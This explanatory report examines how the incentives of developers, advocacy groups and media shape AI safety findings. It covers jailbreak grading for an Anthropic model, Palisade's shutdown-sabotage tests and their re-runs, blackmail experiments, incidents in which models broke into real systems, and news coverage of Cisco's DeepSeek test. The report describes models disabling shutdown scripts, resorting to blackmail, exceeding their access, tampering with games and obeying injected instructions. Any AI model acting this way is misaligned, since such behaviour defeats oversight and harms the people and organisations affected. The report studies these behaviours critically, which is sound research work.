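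The government had its own reasons to take the jailbreak claim seriously. It had been feuding with Anthropic since the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls on Anthropic even before Fable 5 came out. Officials also suspected that an organisation linked to China had gained access to Mythos. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), administration sources complained that Anthropic had not taken the problem seriously and had then enlisted Moussouris, an expert whom the administration regarded as a "radical Democrat".

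Sacks denied that the earlier disputes had anything to do with the controls. Even if he was right, the suspicions about China would have made officials less willing to accept a small risk. The controls are therefore weak evidence of how serious the jailbreak was. The official who spoke to Axios about the models' return said the government had run its own tests. Their results would be better evidence, but Axios does not report them.

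Anthropic needed its new model back on the market, so it had a strong incentive to find that the jailbreak was minor. But it had spent months telling people that Mythos was too dangerous for general release. Sacks used this against the company, pointing out that it had lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon. Anthropic now had to argue that someone could get past the safeguards on a uniquely powerful hacking model without obtaining anything unusual. This argument is coherent, because a powerful model can give ordinary answers, but it depended on re-tests that Anthropic ran itself.

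Moussouris said that Anthropic was not paying her, according to The Atlantic, as quoted in Simon Willison's Weblog (2026). But Anthropic chose her, and her views on export controls were already known. She had spent years helping to win exemptions for defensive security work from an international export control agreement. Her description of what Amazon's researchers did is more useful than her verdict on it, because the description matches Anthropic's and nobody at Amazon has publicly contradicted it.

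### Minor, narrow and universal

In its 30 June post, Anthropic sorts jailbreaks into grades that depend on how its classifiers work. The classifiers are meant to block clearly harmful requests, such as one for a chain of exploits, and ambiguous requests that could come from an attacker or a defender. To avoid missing any of these, Anthropic sets the classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless too. It calls these extra blocked requests the safety margin, which it made larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

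Anthropic graded every reported jailbreak of Fable 5 as minor. A minor jailbreak gets an answer to something in the safety margin, or occasionally to an ambiguous request. The more serious grades are narrow harmful jailbreaks, which unlock a specific harmful behaviour, and universal jailbreaks, which unlock a whole class of them.

A more cautious developer can expect more reports of jailbreaks, because each harmless request that its classifiers block gives testers another chance to show that they got past a safeguard. Amazon's researchers asked Fable 5 to repair code only after it refused to review code for security problems. If Anthropic had allowed such reviews, the researchers would have had no refusal to get around on that task, but the model would have been no safer.

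A model can be "jailbroken" even when no universal jailbreak has been found. Suppose a model's classifiers block 100 kinds of request, of which 60 are harmful and 40 fall in the safety margin. One tester finds a prompt that unlocks one request in the safety margin, and another finds a prompt that unlocks one harmful request. Both can truthfully say they jailbroke the model, and the developer can truthfully say nobody has found a universal jailbreak, because neither prompt unlocks more than one of the 60 harmful requests.

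The developer's statement can also be true of a seriously vulnerable model. If 30 testers each found a prompt for two different harmful requests, together they would have unlocked all 60 without anyone finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic defends against this by making each jailbreak hard to find and by watching for attackers while they work. The absence of a universal jailbreak suggests that an attack takes more effort, but it does not limit how much harm a determined group could do.

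How broad a jailbreak must be to count as universal has also varied. Anthropic's launch post defined a universal jailbreak as something that lets a person use the model as if it had no safeguards. An earlier Anthropic document focused on "highly effective universal jailbreaks", which extract detailed and accurate information for most questions in a field. In the invented example, a prompt that got good answers to 35 of the 60 harmful requests would meet the earlier standard but arguably not the one in the launch post. Anthropic's statement of 12 June used even looser wording, "a wide range of cyber capabilities". A claim of "no universal jailbreak" can therefore mean different things across models or years, depending on the developer's definition.

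### Scoring a jailbreak

Three grades are too coarse to settle a dispute like the one over Amazon's report. Anthropic complained that governments had no agreed standard for when to act, and in the same post it proposed scoring each jailbreak on four criteria. A few days later it published a fuller version of the proposal, which it calls an early draft. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) covered that version on 4 July.

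The table summarizes the four criteria. Its last column applies them to the public facts about Amazon's finding and is not Anthropic's own rating.

| Criterion | Low score | High score | Amazon's finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output speeds up even experts, with severe consequences | None, if Anthropic's re-tests are right |
| Breadth | Works on a single fault | Works on many targets and kinds of attack | Worked on several faults; its full reach is unknown |
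| Ease of weaponization | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try | A simple request, but manual work afterwards |
| Discoverability | Needs months of specialist work, or stays confidential | Already public, or very easy to find | Confidential at first, then in the press within days |

Anthropic adds the four scores and converts the total into a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is supposed to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers may raise the level if they think the total understates the danger, but they may not lower it.

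Under the July draft, scoring stops if a jailbreak adds no capability, and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0 however broad, easy or well known it is. This rule matters a great deal for Amazon's finding. Anthropic illustrates it with Log4Shell, a fault in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to discover the fault at that time would have been severe, because Anthropic assumes that no other tool could have found it. Every security scanner now detects Log4Shell, so a jailbreak that produced the same answer today would be rated CJS-0.

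By this rule, Anthropic's re-tests would put Amazon's finding at CJS-0. A reviewer who suspected that the technique would also work on harder faults could give it a higher score for capability gain, and then the other three criteria would count too. Sacks and Anthropic would still disagree, but about whether the technique ever yields a fault that weaker models miss, which further tests could check.

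Moussouris argued that Fable 5's behaviour was harmless partly because nobody could remove it without damaging the model. Anthropic's draft, by contrast, treats the lack of a quick remedy, when a jailbreak exploits a fundamental ability, as a reason to raise the jailbreak's level. That reason would have been weaker by the end of June, when Anthropic had its new classifier.

Anthropic is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Several of them build models that outsiders will try to jailbreak, so they share an interest in a scale that gives most findings a low grade. The rule against lowering a level limits how far a developer can play down a jailbreak after it is scored, but not how the developer measures the capability gain. Outsiders can check that measurement only if they can see the jailbreak's output and run the same task on other models.

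## Do advocacy-linked groups make agents' misbehaviour sound worse than their data show?

Campaigning groups also test released models. They don't sell guardrails, but they rely on donations and want lawmakers to act, and an alarming result can help with both.

Palisade Research is an American nonprofit that studies how AI agents might escape human control. Volkov (2025), who leads its research, writes in *High Integrity Research Practices at Palisade* that the group builds "demonstrations of AI risks for policymakers and the public". Someone who wants to show that a model can misbehave will look for conditions in which it does, so a demonstration serves a different purpose from a survey of typical behaviour.

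Palisade Research also uses its press coverage to raise money. In an appeal for its 2026 budget, it listed Time, The Wall Street Journal, Fox News and other outlets that had covered its work, and quoted a congressman, Scott Perry, who had cited its findings in a House hearing. Palisade had about seven months of money left, and a fund had promised to match donations up to $1,133,000. Palisade wrote in the appeal that some models disabled a shutdown program even after an explicit instruction to allow shutdown, but it gave no rates and left out its finding that some wordings of the instruction stopped the behaviour almost completely. It did admit in the same appeal that research like its own mostly produces existence proofs, which reveal less than it would like about when and why models misbehave.

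### The shutdown tests

Palisade gave each model a set of simple maths problems and a command that fetched the next one. Partway through, a message warned that using the command again would run a short script that would shut down the computer. The model could run other commands on the same computer, so it could edit or disable the script and carry on. Palisade counted a run as sabotage only if the model succeeded.

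In some runs Palisade also told the model in advance to "allow yourself to be shut down". Xataka On's *OpenAI Just Demonstrated That AI Systems No Longer Obey Unconditionally* reports the first results, from 100 runs per model. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) summarizes Palisade's later tests of thirteen models.

| Test | Instruction about shutdown | Share of runs with sabotage |
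|---|---|---|
| First | None | o3 79%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 9%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 3% |
| First | Allow it | codex-mini 12%, o3 7%, o4-mini 1%, Gemini and Claude 0% |
| Later | None | o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 between 88% and 95% |
| Later | Allow it | Grok 4 72%, o3 2%, GPT-5 0% |
| Later | Allow it even if that interrupts the task | Grok 4 67% |
| Later | Allow it before "literally any other instruction" | Grok 4 2% |

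*Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025), Palisade's own account, opens by reporting that OpenAI's models sometimes circumvent shutdown even when explicitly told to allow it. A few paragraphs later, it reports that o3 did so in 79 out of 100 runs. Both statements are true, but the 79 comes from runs without that instruction, and adding it cut the rate to 7 per cent. A reader who combines the two statements will overstate how often o3 disobeyed the instruction by more than tenfold.

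The same post also reports that Grok 3, Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus never interfered with the script, with or without the instruction. The researchers concluded that current models posed no significant threat.

After the first announcement, some commenters argued that the instructions conflicted, since a model could not both finish the problems and let the computer shut down. Palisade then tried four clearer wordings. When told to allow shutdown "even if you have not completed the task", OpenAI's codex-mini still prevented it in 47 per cent of runs, far above the 12 per cent recorded earlier with a less clear instruction. Palisade explains in a footnote that it had also changed the set-up in ways that raised the rate, mainly by moving the instruction from the user's message to the system prompt. It had a fair reason to do so, because commenters had suggested that models ignored the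 instruction only because it came from the user, and OpenAI trains its models to give the system prompt priority. But the change means that the two rates are not directly comparable.

### A developer's re-run

Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind built a similar test and published the results in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). Google DeepMind makes Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the models that had sabotaged Palisade's script, so the company would have benefited from a harmless explanation for the sabotage.

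They first used a criterion that made Gemini look worse. Any response to the warning other than immediately asking for the next problem counted as non-compliance, even an attempt to save work or hand in the answers early. Gemini failed to comply by that standard in 93 per cent of 1,000 runs without an advance instruction, and in 16 per cent with one. Palisade's figures for the same model were 9 and 0 per cent. The set-ups differed in some details, but the definition of non-compliance probably explains most of the gap between 9 and 93 per cent.

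The researchers then read the reasoning Gemini wrote before each action. When it failed to comply with a shutdown despite an advance instruction to do so, it wrote that it needed to finish the maths or at least save its progress. In 89 per cent of those runs, it also wrote that the shutdown message might be part of the challenge. The researchers therefore rewrote the instruction to state that shutdown took precedence over everything else. They also told Gemini to keep asking for the next problem, because it had sometimes treated silence as the right way to accept a shutdown.

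Gemini complied in all 1,000 runs with the new wording, and in all 1,000 when the researchers added that they would wipe it and a newer model would replace it. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini did the same in 500 runs each. In a further test, the shutdown order arrived only after the model had submitted its answers, so resisting could protect only the model itself. All three models complied every time.

With no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate is probably below 0.4 per cent, but only for that wording in that test. The researchers did not claim that their instruction would work elsewhere. They also tried Palisade's clearer wordings in their set-up and found them less effective than their own instruction. They had written that instruction after studying where Gemini went wrong, which most people who deploy an agent will not have done.

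A small outside check supports both teams' numbers. A participant in a one-week project run by BlueDot Impact, which offers courses in AI safety, repeated Palisade's test on o4-mini. The model bypassed shutdown in about 15 per cent of 100 runs, compared with 23.4 per cent of Palisade's 1,000, a difference that the smaller sample could explain. With instructions modelled on Google DeepMind's, the rate was zero. A commenter on Palisade's post had already got similar results with a different prompt, which described shutdown as part of how the task would be scored. With that prompt, o3 never avoided shutdown in 100 runs and codex-mini avoided it once.

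### "Resist" and "survival drive"

In the runs that Palisade counted, a model altered or disabled a program that would have stopped it, and "sabotage" is a fair word for that. "Resist" needs more evidence, because it implies that the model was trying to prevent the shutdown. "Survival drive" needs more still, because it implies that the model did so out of a desire to go on existing.

Schlatter and colleagues posed the last phrase as a question in a heading and tested it. When they warned models that they would "never run again" after the shutdown, every model they tested avoided shutdown more often. They wrote that this suggested survival-oriented behaviour in some circumstances, but also called the prompt particularly unrealistic and thought the models had probably recognised it as fiction. When they asked models to explain the sabotage, the usual answer was that the task was unfinished.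 When the commenter who rewrote the prompt added a very similar warning, the rates stayed between 0 and 2 per cent.

The evidence favours the mundane explanation that the models were trying to finish their work, and Palisade mostly accepts it. In its fundraising appeal, Palisade describes the models as avoiding shutdown "in order to continue pursuing their goals" and links the behaviour to training that makes models "go hard" at tasks. Google DeepMind's results therefore refute a stronger claim than the one Palisade usually makes. However, Perry said in Congress that the AI had chosen to further its own goals over those of the people who wrote the code, which sounds like a survival drive or worse. Palisade repeated Perry's claim to donors without comment.

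The dull explanation does not make the behaviour safe. One commenter on Google DeepMind's post argued that obstructing a shutdown to finish a task is what AI risk theorists have long predicted, because staying switched on helps with almost any goal. An instruction may suppress the behaviour in one test without removing the reasoning behind it. One of the researchers replied that a model protecting a particular task in particular circumstances is different from one that has learned to preserve itself in general, and that this test gives no evidence of general self-preservation. They disagreed more about what future models will do than about what these models did.

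Thorstad, a philosopher who doubts several arguments for catastrophic risk from AI, gives four reasons for caution about Palisade's larger study: the task involved no serious harm, it was one study of one task, most of the persistent cases came from one of the thirteen models, and Google DeepMind's instructions removed the behaviour. The concentration in one model is the strongest objection to any general claim about AI models. When plainly instructed to allow shutdown, GPT-5 and o3 almost always complied, while Grok 4 usually did not. The objection that this was a single study is now somewhat weaker, because researchers have since looked for the same behaviour elsewhere.

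### A robot dog and newer agents

Palisade Research's next study, *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* (2026), used a language model to control a robot dog that patrolled a room containing a large red button marked "DOG SHUTDOWN". When the model saw a person press the button, it acted to prevent the shutdown, such as by changing the relevant code, in 3 of 10 trials with the real robot and 52 of 100 simulated trials. An explicit instruction to allow shutdown lowered the simulated rate, but not to zero.

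The robot's result of three out of ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. Palisade calls the study a demo. The simulation supplies nearly all the statistical evidence, and the robot adds a picture that a policymaker will remember. The study extends the finding beyond maths problems, but it tests the same conflict between finishing a task and accepting a shutdown, so it provides little evidence about the cause.

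Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, tested seven newer models on more ordinary work. They took recordings of agents doing programming and other computer tasks, inserted one of six shutdown requests at ten points, and asked each model to respond. The models could check whether a request came from the authorised operator. Across 63,000 tests, they failed to comply with 0.8 per cent of requests on one set of programming tasks, 3.6 per cent on a set of command-line tasks and 1.4 per cent in recorded conversations with real developers. These rates are far below Palisade's headline figures, even though the study counted continuing to work as a failure.

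The low rates show that 79 or 95 per cent would be a poor estimate of what agents do in general. They are not evidence that Palisade measured badly, because the models and tasks were different. Some results were bad despite the low averages. Qwen 3.8 27B, an open-weight model, ignored or refused 11.7 per cent of requests on the command-line tasks, and some models verified that a request was genuine and still did not stop.

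Without the check on the sender's identity, Claude Fable 5's failure rate on the command-line tasks rose from 0 to 23 per cent, and Qwen's rose to 47.5 per cent. But an agent that obeys every unsigned message is easy to hijack. When Biyani and colleagues hid fake shutdown requests in the files the agents were reading, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32 and Fable 5 obeyed one. So some of what a tester would record as resistance to shutdown is caution about who is giving the order. The same may be true of Palisade's first runs, in which the warning arrived as a program's output and the user hadn't mentioned it beforehand.

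### What good records can prove

Palisade keeps better records than many research groups. Volkov describes a system in which an outside service logs every exchange with a model, so researchers cannot alter the record later, and anyone on the team can trace a number in a chart back to the runs behind it. For the shutdown tests, Palisade published its code and unfiltered transcripts. Google DeepMind's researchers used the transcripts to design their re-run, and the BlueDot participant used the code.

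Volkov also says that a critic who attacked one of Palisade's papers in a widely read Twitter thread withdrew the claim after Palisade showed them its data.

Records like these protect against invented or altered results. They do less to stop testers from choosing scenarios that favour misbehaviour or from claiming more than the transcripts show, although they let outsiders notice both.

Critics of Palisade's chess study object that it defined a "hack" too broadly. Palisade set language models to play against Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any of them, and found that some tried to win by tampering with the game. According to *Lessons from a Chimp*, o3 tried to rewrite the position of the pieces in 74 per cent of games and DeepSeek R1 in 8 per cent. The critics accept that the finding about o3 was warranted, but object that Palisade also counted unexpected moves as hacks, on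 the ground that the model might be trying to confuse its opponent. A model that is simply bad at chess will also make unexpected moves.

### The chimpanzee argument and its answers

*Lessons from a Chimp*, by twelve researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, suggests that non-financial motives may have affected the whole field. Most people who study scheming are sincerely worried about powerful AI, many belong to one close-knit community, and worried people tend to interpret ambiguous behaviour as a sign of what they fear.

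One of their examples came from a developer, OpenAI, whose report on GPT-4 described how the model had deceived a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, into solving a puzzle meant to keep out machines. People who retell the story often leave out that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and did the browsing, because the model could not browse the web itself.

They make a sharper point about test scenarios in which two instructions conflict. Nobody would be frightened if a model were told to recommend one dessert, then told that another was better, and wavered between the two. A model that wavers between finishing its maths and shutting down may be doing the same thing, and the menace comes from the researchers' scenario.

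Muddled instructions are a good reason not to infer a motive when an agent disables its off switch, but a weaker reason not to worry about the result, because the agent is still running. Rajamanoharan and Nanda similarly regard the shutdown results as evidence of a risk of accidents, not as evidence that models pursue aims of their own.

Defenders of this research also argue that a single counterexample can refute a developer's claim that its model always follows certain rules, and that a control group adds little in such cases. They say the critics' demand for controls applies mainly to claims about how often or why a model misbehaves. They add that words such as "deceive" are hard to avoid, because any definition of deception refers to what somebody believes, and most people would find a paper without such words difficult to follow.

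The critics also consider the defence that the stakes are high enough to justify treating weak evidence as a warning. They reply that judging evidence by the importance of its conclusion leads to groupthink, and that careless work will discredit the field. People can also act on a small chance of disaster without describing it as a large one.

The institute depends on developers for access, so it has some reason to prefer measured language about their products. But the paper says that scheming may be a real danger, and its criticisms of particular studies are easy to check.

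### Good causes and white hat bias

Obesity research offers evidence that good intentions can distort how scientists report results. In a 2010 paper in the International Journal of Obesity, Mark Cope and David Allison used the name "white hat bias" for distorting information to serve ends that people regard as righteous. They looked at how later papers cited two trials that had tried to reduce children's consumption of sugary drinks. The trials had found little overall effect on weight, but most of the papers that cited them described the results as stronger evidence against sugary drinks than they were.

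Allison had received money from food and drink companies, which had an obvious interest in the conclusion. But anyone can compare a citation with the trial it cites, so readers do not have to take his word for the finding. In Cope and Allison's main example, other people distorted the results when they retold them after publication. Perry's summary of the shutdown tests fits that pattern.

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes an event in California where Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, spoke frankly about retitling a video on an Anthropic experiment. In the experiment, a chatbot facing shutdown suggested blackmail. The video did badly at first, but it reached 10 million views after Spartz replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a word based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper. Palisade's founder, Jeffrey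 Ladish, spoke at the same event about explaining AI risk to ordinary people, though nothing in the article suggests that he had a part in the video.

### Three imaginary teenagers

The Center for Countering Digital Hate campaigns about a different danger, the harm that online products do to their users. Its report *Fake Friend* (2025) describes the group's methods as "innovative research, public campaigns and policy advocacy". The group says in the report's subtitle that ChatGPT "betrays vulnerable teens".

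Researchers invented three 13-year-olds, one each for self-harm and suicide, eating disorders, and substance abuse. Each character had 20 fixed prompts, and the test produced 1,200 responses (Vilcarino, 2025, in Education Week). According to *Fake friend*, Altiorem's summary of the report, the group rated 638 of them (53 per cent) harmful. The rate was highest for eating disorders, at 66 per cent.

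The figure of 1,200 responses makes the test look larger than it was. There were only 60 prompts, so the researchers must have sent each about 20 times. Repeating a prompt shows how consistently ChatGPT handles it, but not how ChatGPT would handle other prompts. The responses also came through the API, whereas a real 13-year-old would use the app, which may have its own protections.

The group's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, made a stronger claim than its data supported. In an Associated Press story carried by PBS News, *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*, he called ChatGPT's guardrails "completely ineffective" and then "barely there", although his group rated 47 per cent of the responses as not harmful. The reporters, who reviewed more than three hours of conversations, found that the chatbot typically warned against the risky activity but then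 gave detailed, personalised plans for it. That is a serious failure, and the reporters described it more precisely than Ahmed did.

In October 2025 the Center published a second test, in which it sent the same 120 prompts to GPT-5 and the older GPT-4o. It rated 63 of GPT-5's answers harmful and 52 of GPT-4o's. If the answers are independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 15 per cent of the time, so the test is much better evidence that both models often failed on these prompts than that GPT-5 was less safe.

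The group later worked with CNN to compare more products. *ChatGPT, Meta AI, and Gemini help plan violence, report says* (2026) covers this test of ten chatbots, in which researchers posed as two 13-year-old boys. Eight of the ten helped plan violent crimes in more than half of their responses. A comparison like this is more informative than a single rate because the two chatbots that did better show that the prompts could be handled safely.

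### Developers' own alarming reports

Developers' own tests often look about as alarming as those of advocacy groups, which suggests that the groups are not inventing the problem. Anthropic, for example, ran the blackmail experiment that Spartz retold. *The Law of Stop* (2026) gives blackmail rates from that study of 96 per cent for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80 per cent for GPT-4.1 and 79 per cent for DeepSeek R1. Anthropic acknowledged that the scenario was artificial. Its researchers had closed off other ways for the model to reach its goal, and they called one variant "extremely contrived". Developers can evidently design tests to produce bad behaviour, as advocacy groups can, and publish the worst figures about their own models.

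More important evidence comes from unplanned incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during security exercises. The models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left them connected. Anthropic encouraged other laboratories to review their records, and noted that OpenAI had disclosed nine days earlier that several of its models had broken out of a test environment.

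In September Anthropic published a longer study, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, in which it added a fourth case and judged the first three more harshly. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a widely used public software library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password or key leaked by one of them to get into a real security company's database. When Anthropic recreated parts of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models about 30 per cent.

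These incidents resemble what Palisade observed more than what Perry described. The models kept working on the exercise they had been given after they should have stopped. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the task or tried to hide what they had done. Because the harm was real this time, Palisade's basic warning that agents may override a limit to finish a job looks less exaggerated.

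Anthropic may have had its own reasons to be frank. It had to notify the organisations affected, so the story could have come out anyway, and it cites the incidents as one reason for supporting slower AI development. But the study also includes admissions that did not benefit the company, including that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe.

Anthropic also withdrew part of its July account, which had described the incidents as closer to operational failures because Claude's written reasoning repeatedly called the internet a simulation. Its researchers later re-ran the episodes with altered evidence and concluded that Claude's reasoning had been biased toward that belief despite strong signs that the systems were real. They wrote that they should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what it said. Taking Claude's reasoning literally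 in July had made its behaviour look more innocent than it was, whereas *Lessons from a Chimp* warns that literal readings can make a model's behaviour look sinister.

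## Which findings do the news media pick up, and what do they leave out?

Few people read Palisade's transcripts or Cisco's charts. Most learn of such findings from news stories that editors have selected and given headlines. The best evidence on what editors gain from a negative headline comes from Upworthy, an American website that pioneered clickbait in the early 2010s.

Upworthy showed visitors different headlines for the same story at random and counted the clicks. In *Negativity drives online news consumption*, Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) started with 22,743 of these experiments from 2013 to 2015. They dropped those that had tried only one headline, which left 12,448 experiments and more than 205 million headline views. The random assignment let them separate the effect of a headline's wording from that of the story's subject.

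In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each extra negative word raised the click rate by 2.3 per cent, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0 per cent. These are relative changes, so at the average click rate of 1.39 per cent, one more negative word would raise the number of clicks per 100,000 views from about 1,390 to 1,422. Other features of a headline can matter far more. In one experiment the researchers give as an example, all four headlines contained a negative word, but their click rates ranged from 0.66 to 1.10 per cent.

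Words linked to fear lowered the click rate, although the researchers had predicted they would raise it. This counts against the idea that fear sells. Words linked to sadness raised the click rate, and words linked to anger had no clear effect.

The main finding has survived two checks. Matias (2024), who helped to publish Upworthy's data, reported that 22 per cent of the experiments may not have assigned headlines at random, probably because of a technical fault in 2013. When Robertson and colleagues left those experiments out, their results barely changed. Reiss and Roggenkamp (2025), in *A Comment on "Negativity Drives Online News Consumption"*, used language models to assess each headline's meaning instead of counting words from a list, as the original study had. They still found that negative headlines got more clicks, but not that positive ones got fewer.

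*Negative news posts are less prevalent and generate lower user engagement* (Talaga, Batorski and Wojcieszak, 2025) found a different pattern in 6.1 million Facebook posts by 97 news organisations in six countries. Negative posts drew about 15 per cent fewer reactions and 13 per cent fewer comments than other posts, with no clear difference in shares. This is consistent with the Upworthy result because the study compared different stories, not different headlines for one story, and someone may read a grim post to the end without wanting to "like" it. Findings on sharing also conflict, since *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* reports the pattern in its title.

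Editors therefore gain a little from putting a darker headline on a story they already have, but it is much less certain that they gain from picking darker stories.

### From press release to news story

Exaggeration can also enter a story before a journalist sees it. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) collected 462 press releases on health research that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, along with the papers behind them and 668 news stories. They looked for advice that went beyond the paper, correlations presented as causes, and animal results presented as human ones. Each kind of exaggeration appeared in between 33 and 40 per cent of the relevant press releases.

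*The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) repeated the study with 348 press releases from 2014 and 2015. The table shows the share of news stories that exaggerated when the press release did and when it didn't.

| Kind of exaggeration | 2011, exaggerated release | 2011, accurate release | 2014–15, exaggerated release | 2014–15, accurate release |
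|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 58% | 17% | 49% | 60% |
| Correlation presented as cause | 81% | 18% | 82% | 16% |
| Animal result presented as human | 86% | 10% | 72% | 9% |

The link for advice did not replicate. Bratton and colleagues suspect this is because their definition counted a sensible warning as exaggeration if the scientific paper had not included it. The other two links replicated well. They are correlations, and may arise because some studies tempt both press officers and journalists to exaggerate. But so many reporters work from press releases that copying is the obvious explanation.

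Exaggeration didn't clearly win more coverage. In the 2011 sample, 57 per cent of the press releases that exaggerated a causal claim got into the news, against 50 per cent of those that did not. In the later sample, the figures were 57 and 56 per cent. The 2011 sample was too small to rule out a real advantage of up to 22 percentage points, and Bratton and colleagues cite a Dutch study in which exaggerated press releases were 1.5 times as likely to get coverage. Press officers may also worry too much that caveats reduce coverage. In the 2011 sample, 69 per cent of the releases that qualified their causal claims got covered, against 51 per cent of those that did not, though few releases had caveats and the difference could be due to chance.

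### The tone of AI news

Studies of AI coverage have found that it is not uniformly alarmist. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026) analysed three leading American dailies and found a mostly cautious tone, with more attention to everyday uses than to speculative futures. Articles were more positive when the only people discussing a tool were its developers or vendors. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a similar study of newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil between 2020 and 2023, which found the coverage more critical than people had assumed. According to *The guarded engagement loop*, a large study of global reporting found that most AI headlines were neutral and that negative ones outnumbered positive ones.

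*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* found that the AI risks the media prioritized differed among the six countries it compared, and between left-leaning and right-leaning outlets in the United States.

These findings describe AI news in general, and a newspaper whose overall coverage is restrained can still report only the worst result from a safety test. The finding about vendors implies one way this could happen, which is that a story with one interested source tends to take on that source's tone. Developers are cheerful about their own products, while a security company discussing somebody else's model has an interest in making it sound dangerous.

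### Cisco's 100 per cent in the news

Coverage of Cisco's test of DeepSeek R1 shows how reporters handled a vendor's claims. Cisco's post included three facts that helped put the attacks' 100 per cent success rate in proportion: the test used only 50 harmful requests, Meta's Llama failed on 96 per cent of them, and Cisco sells the kind of protection the post recommends.

Tangermann's *DeepSeek Failed Every Single Security Test, Researchers Found* covered the post for the website Futurism on the day it came out and credited the magazine Wired with spotting it. Fortune published Dyos's *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts* (2025). Other technology sites followed: Gizmodo with *DeepSeek Gets an ‘F’ in Safety From Researchers*, TechRadar with *DeepSeek ‘incredibly vulnerable’ to attacks, research claims*, Techzine with *DeepSeek is unsafe and it's got nothing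 to do with China* and Capacity Media with *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals*. Salman's *DeepSeek Lacks Filters When Recommending Questionable Tutorials* covered the tests for the hardware site Wccftech. The table compares these articles with SecurityWeek's.

| Article | 50 requests | Llama's 96% | Cisco's commercial interest | Error about the test |
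|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyos | Yes | No | No | Calls the requests 50 common jailbreak prompts |
| Gizmodo | Yes | Yes | No | Says R1 failed to block a single attack attempt |
| TechRadar | Yes | Yes | No | Gives a rate for "GPT 1.5 Pro", which does not exist |
| Tangermann | Yes | Yes | No | Calls the requests 50 jailbreaking prompts |
| SecurityWeek | Yes | As the top of a range, without naming Llama | Says only that Cisco had bought an AI security firm | Says every jailbreak attempt worked |
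| Techzine | Yes | Yes | Names the Robust Intelligence unit, not its business | Credits OpenAI's chatbots with robust guardrails |
| Capacity Media | No | No | No | Says rivals' guardrails blocked the prompts |
| Salman | Yes | No | Does not name Cisco | Credits the 50 tests to another company, Adversa |

Seven of the eight articles gave the sample size. Half gave Llama's figure and attributed it to Llama. Cisco had given that figure only in a chart, so these articles were fairer to DeepSeek than Cisco's own text was. Despite its headline, CX Today's *Cisco Researchers Shred DeepSeek, Blast Its Safety and Security* also reported that R1 had not done considerably worse than Llama or GPT-4o. Leaving Llama out made R1 look much worse by comparison. In Fortune, Dyos compared R1 only with OpenAI's o1-preview, at 26 per cent, so readers saw a gap of 74 points, while Gizmodo's readers could also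 see the 4-point gap with Llama.

None of the eight mentioned that Cisco sells guardrails. Tangermann called it a "hardware conglomerate", which is accurate but omits the relevant part of its business. Techzine advised companies that wanted to use R1 securely to add their own guardrails or choose a vendor that already had them. Cisco's summary ends with similar advice, but Techzine's readers could not tell that Cisco stood to profit if companies followed it.

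Four of the errors come from misunderstanding what the 50 items were. They were harmful requests, and Cisco's program searched for a jailbreak that worked on each. Dyos, Gizmodo, Tangermann and SecurityWeek all wrote as if Cisco had tried a fixed set of jailbreaks on R1 and every one had worked, which makes R1 sound weaker than the test could show. Cisco had encouraged this reading by writing that R1 "failed to block a single harmful prompt".

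Articles by Dyos, TechRadar, Tangermann, Capacity Media and CX Today all repeat that phrase of Cisco's. Several articles also repeat its claim of a stark contrast with other models, including TweakTown's *DeepSeek AI found to be stunningly vulnerable to jailbreaking*. TweakTown lists Microsoft among the companies compared, even though Cisco tested no Microsoft model. Sumner and colleagues found the same pattern in health news, where journalists mostly passed on exaggerations that somebody else had written. Reporters can also add their own, as when they turned SPLX's score of 11 for GPT-5 into an "89%" jailbreak rate.

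Several articles backed up Cisco's result with findings from other companies. Gizmodo and Tangermann cited Adversa, and Capacity Media cited Enkrypt AI, which had found R1 to be 11 times as likely as o1 to produce harmful output. Cisco, Adversa and Enkrypt AI all sell AI security, and Tangermann's article ends with a warning from Adversa's chief executive: "If you’re not continuously red-teaming your AI, you’re already compromised." The vendors were right that R1 was easy to jailbreak, as the US government's later tests confirmed. But their agreement in February was weaker evidence than the independent confirmation readers would naturally take it for, because a vendor that had found R1 fairly robust would have had little reason to tell a reporter.

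### The shutdown story

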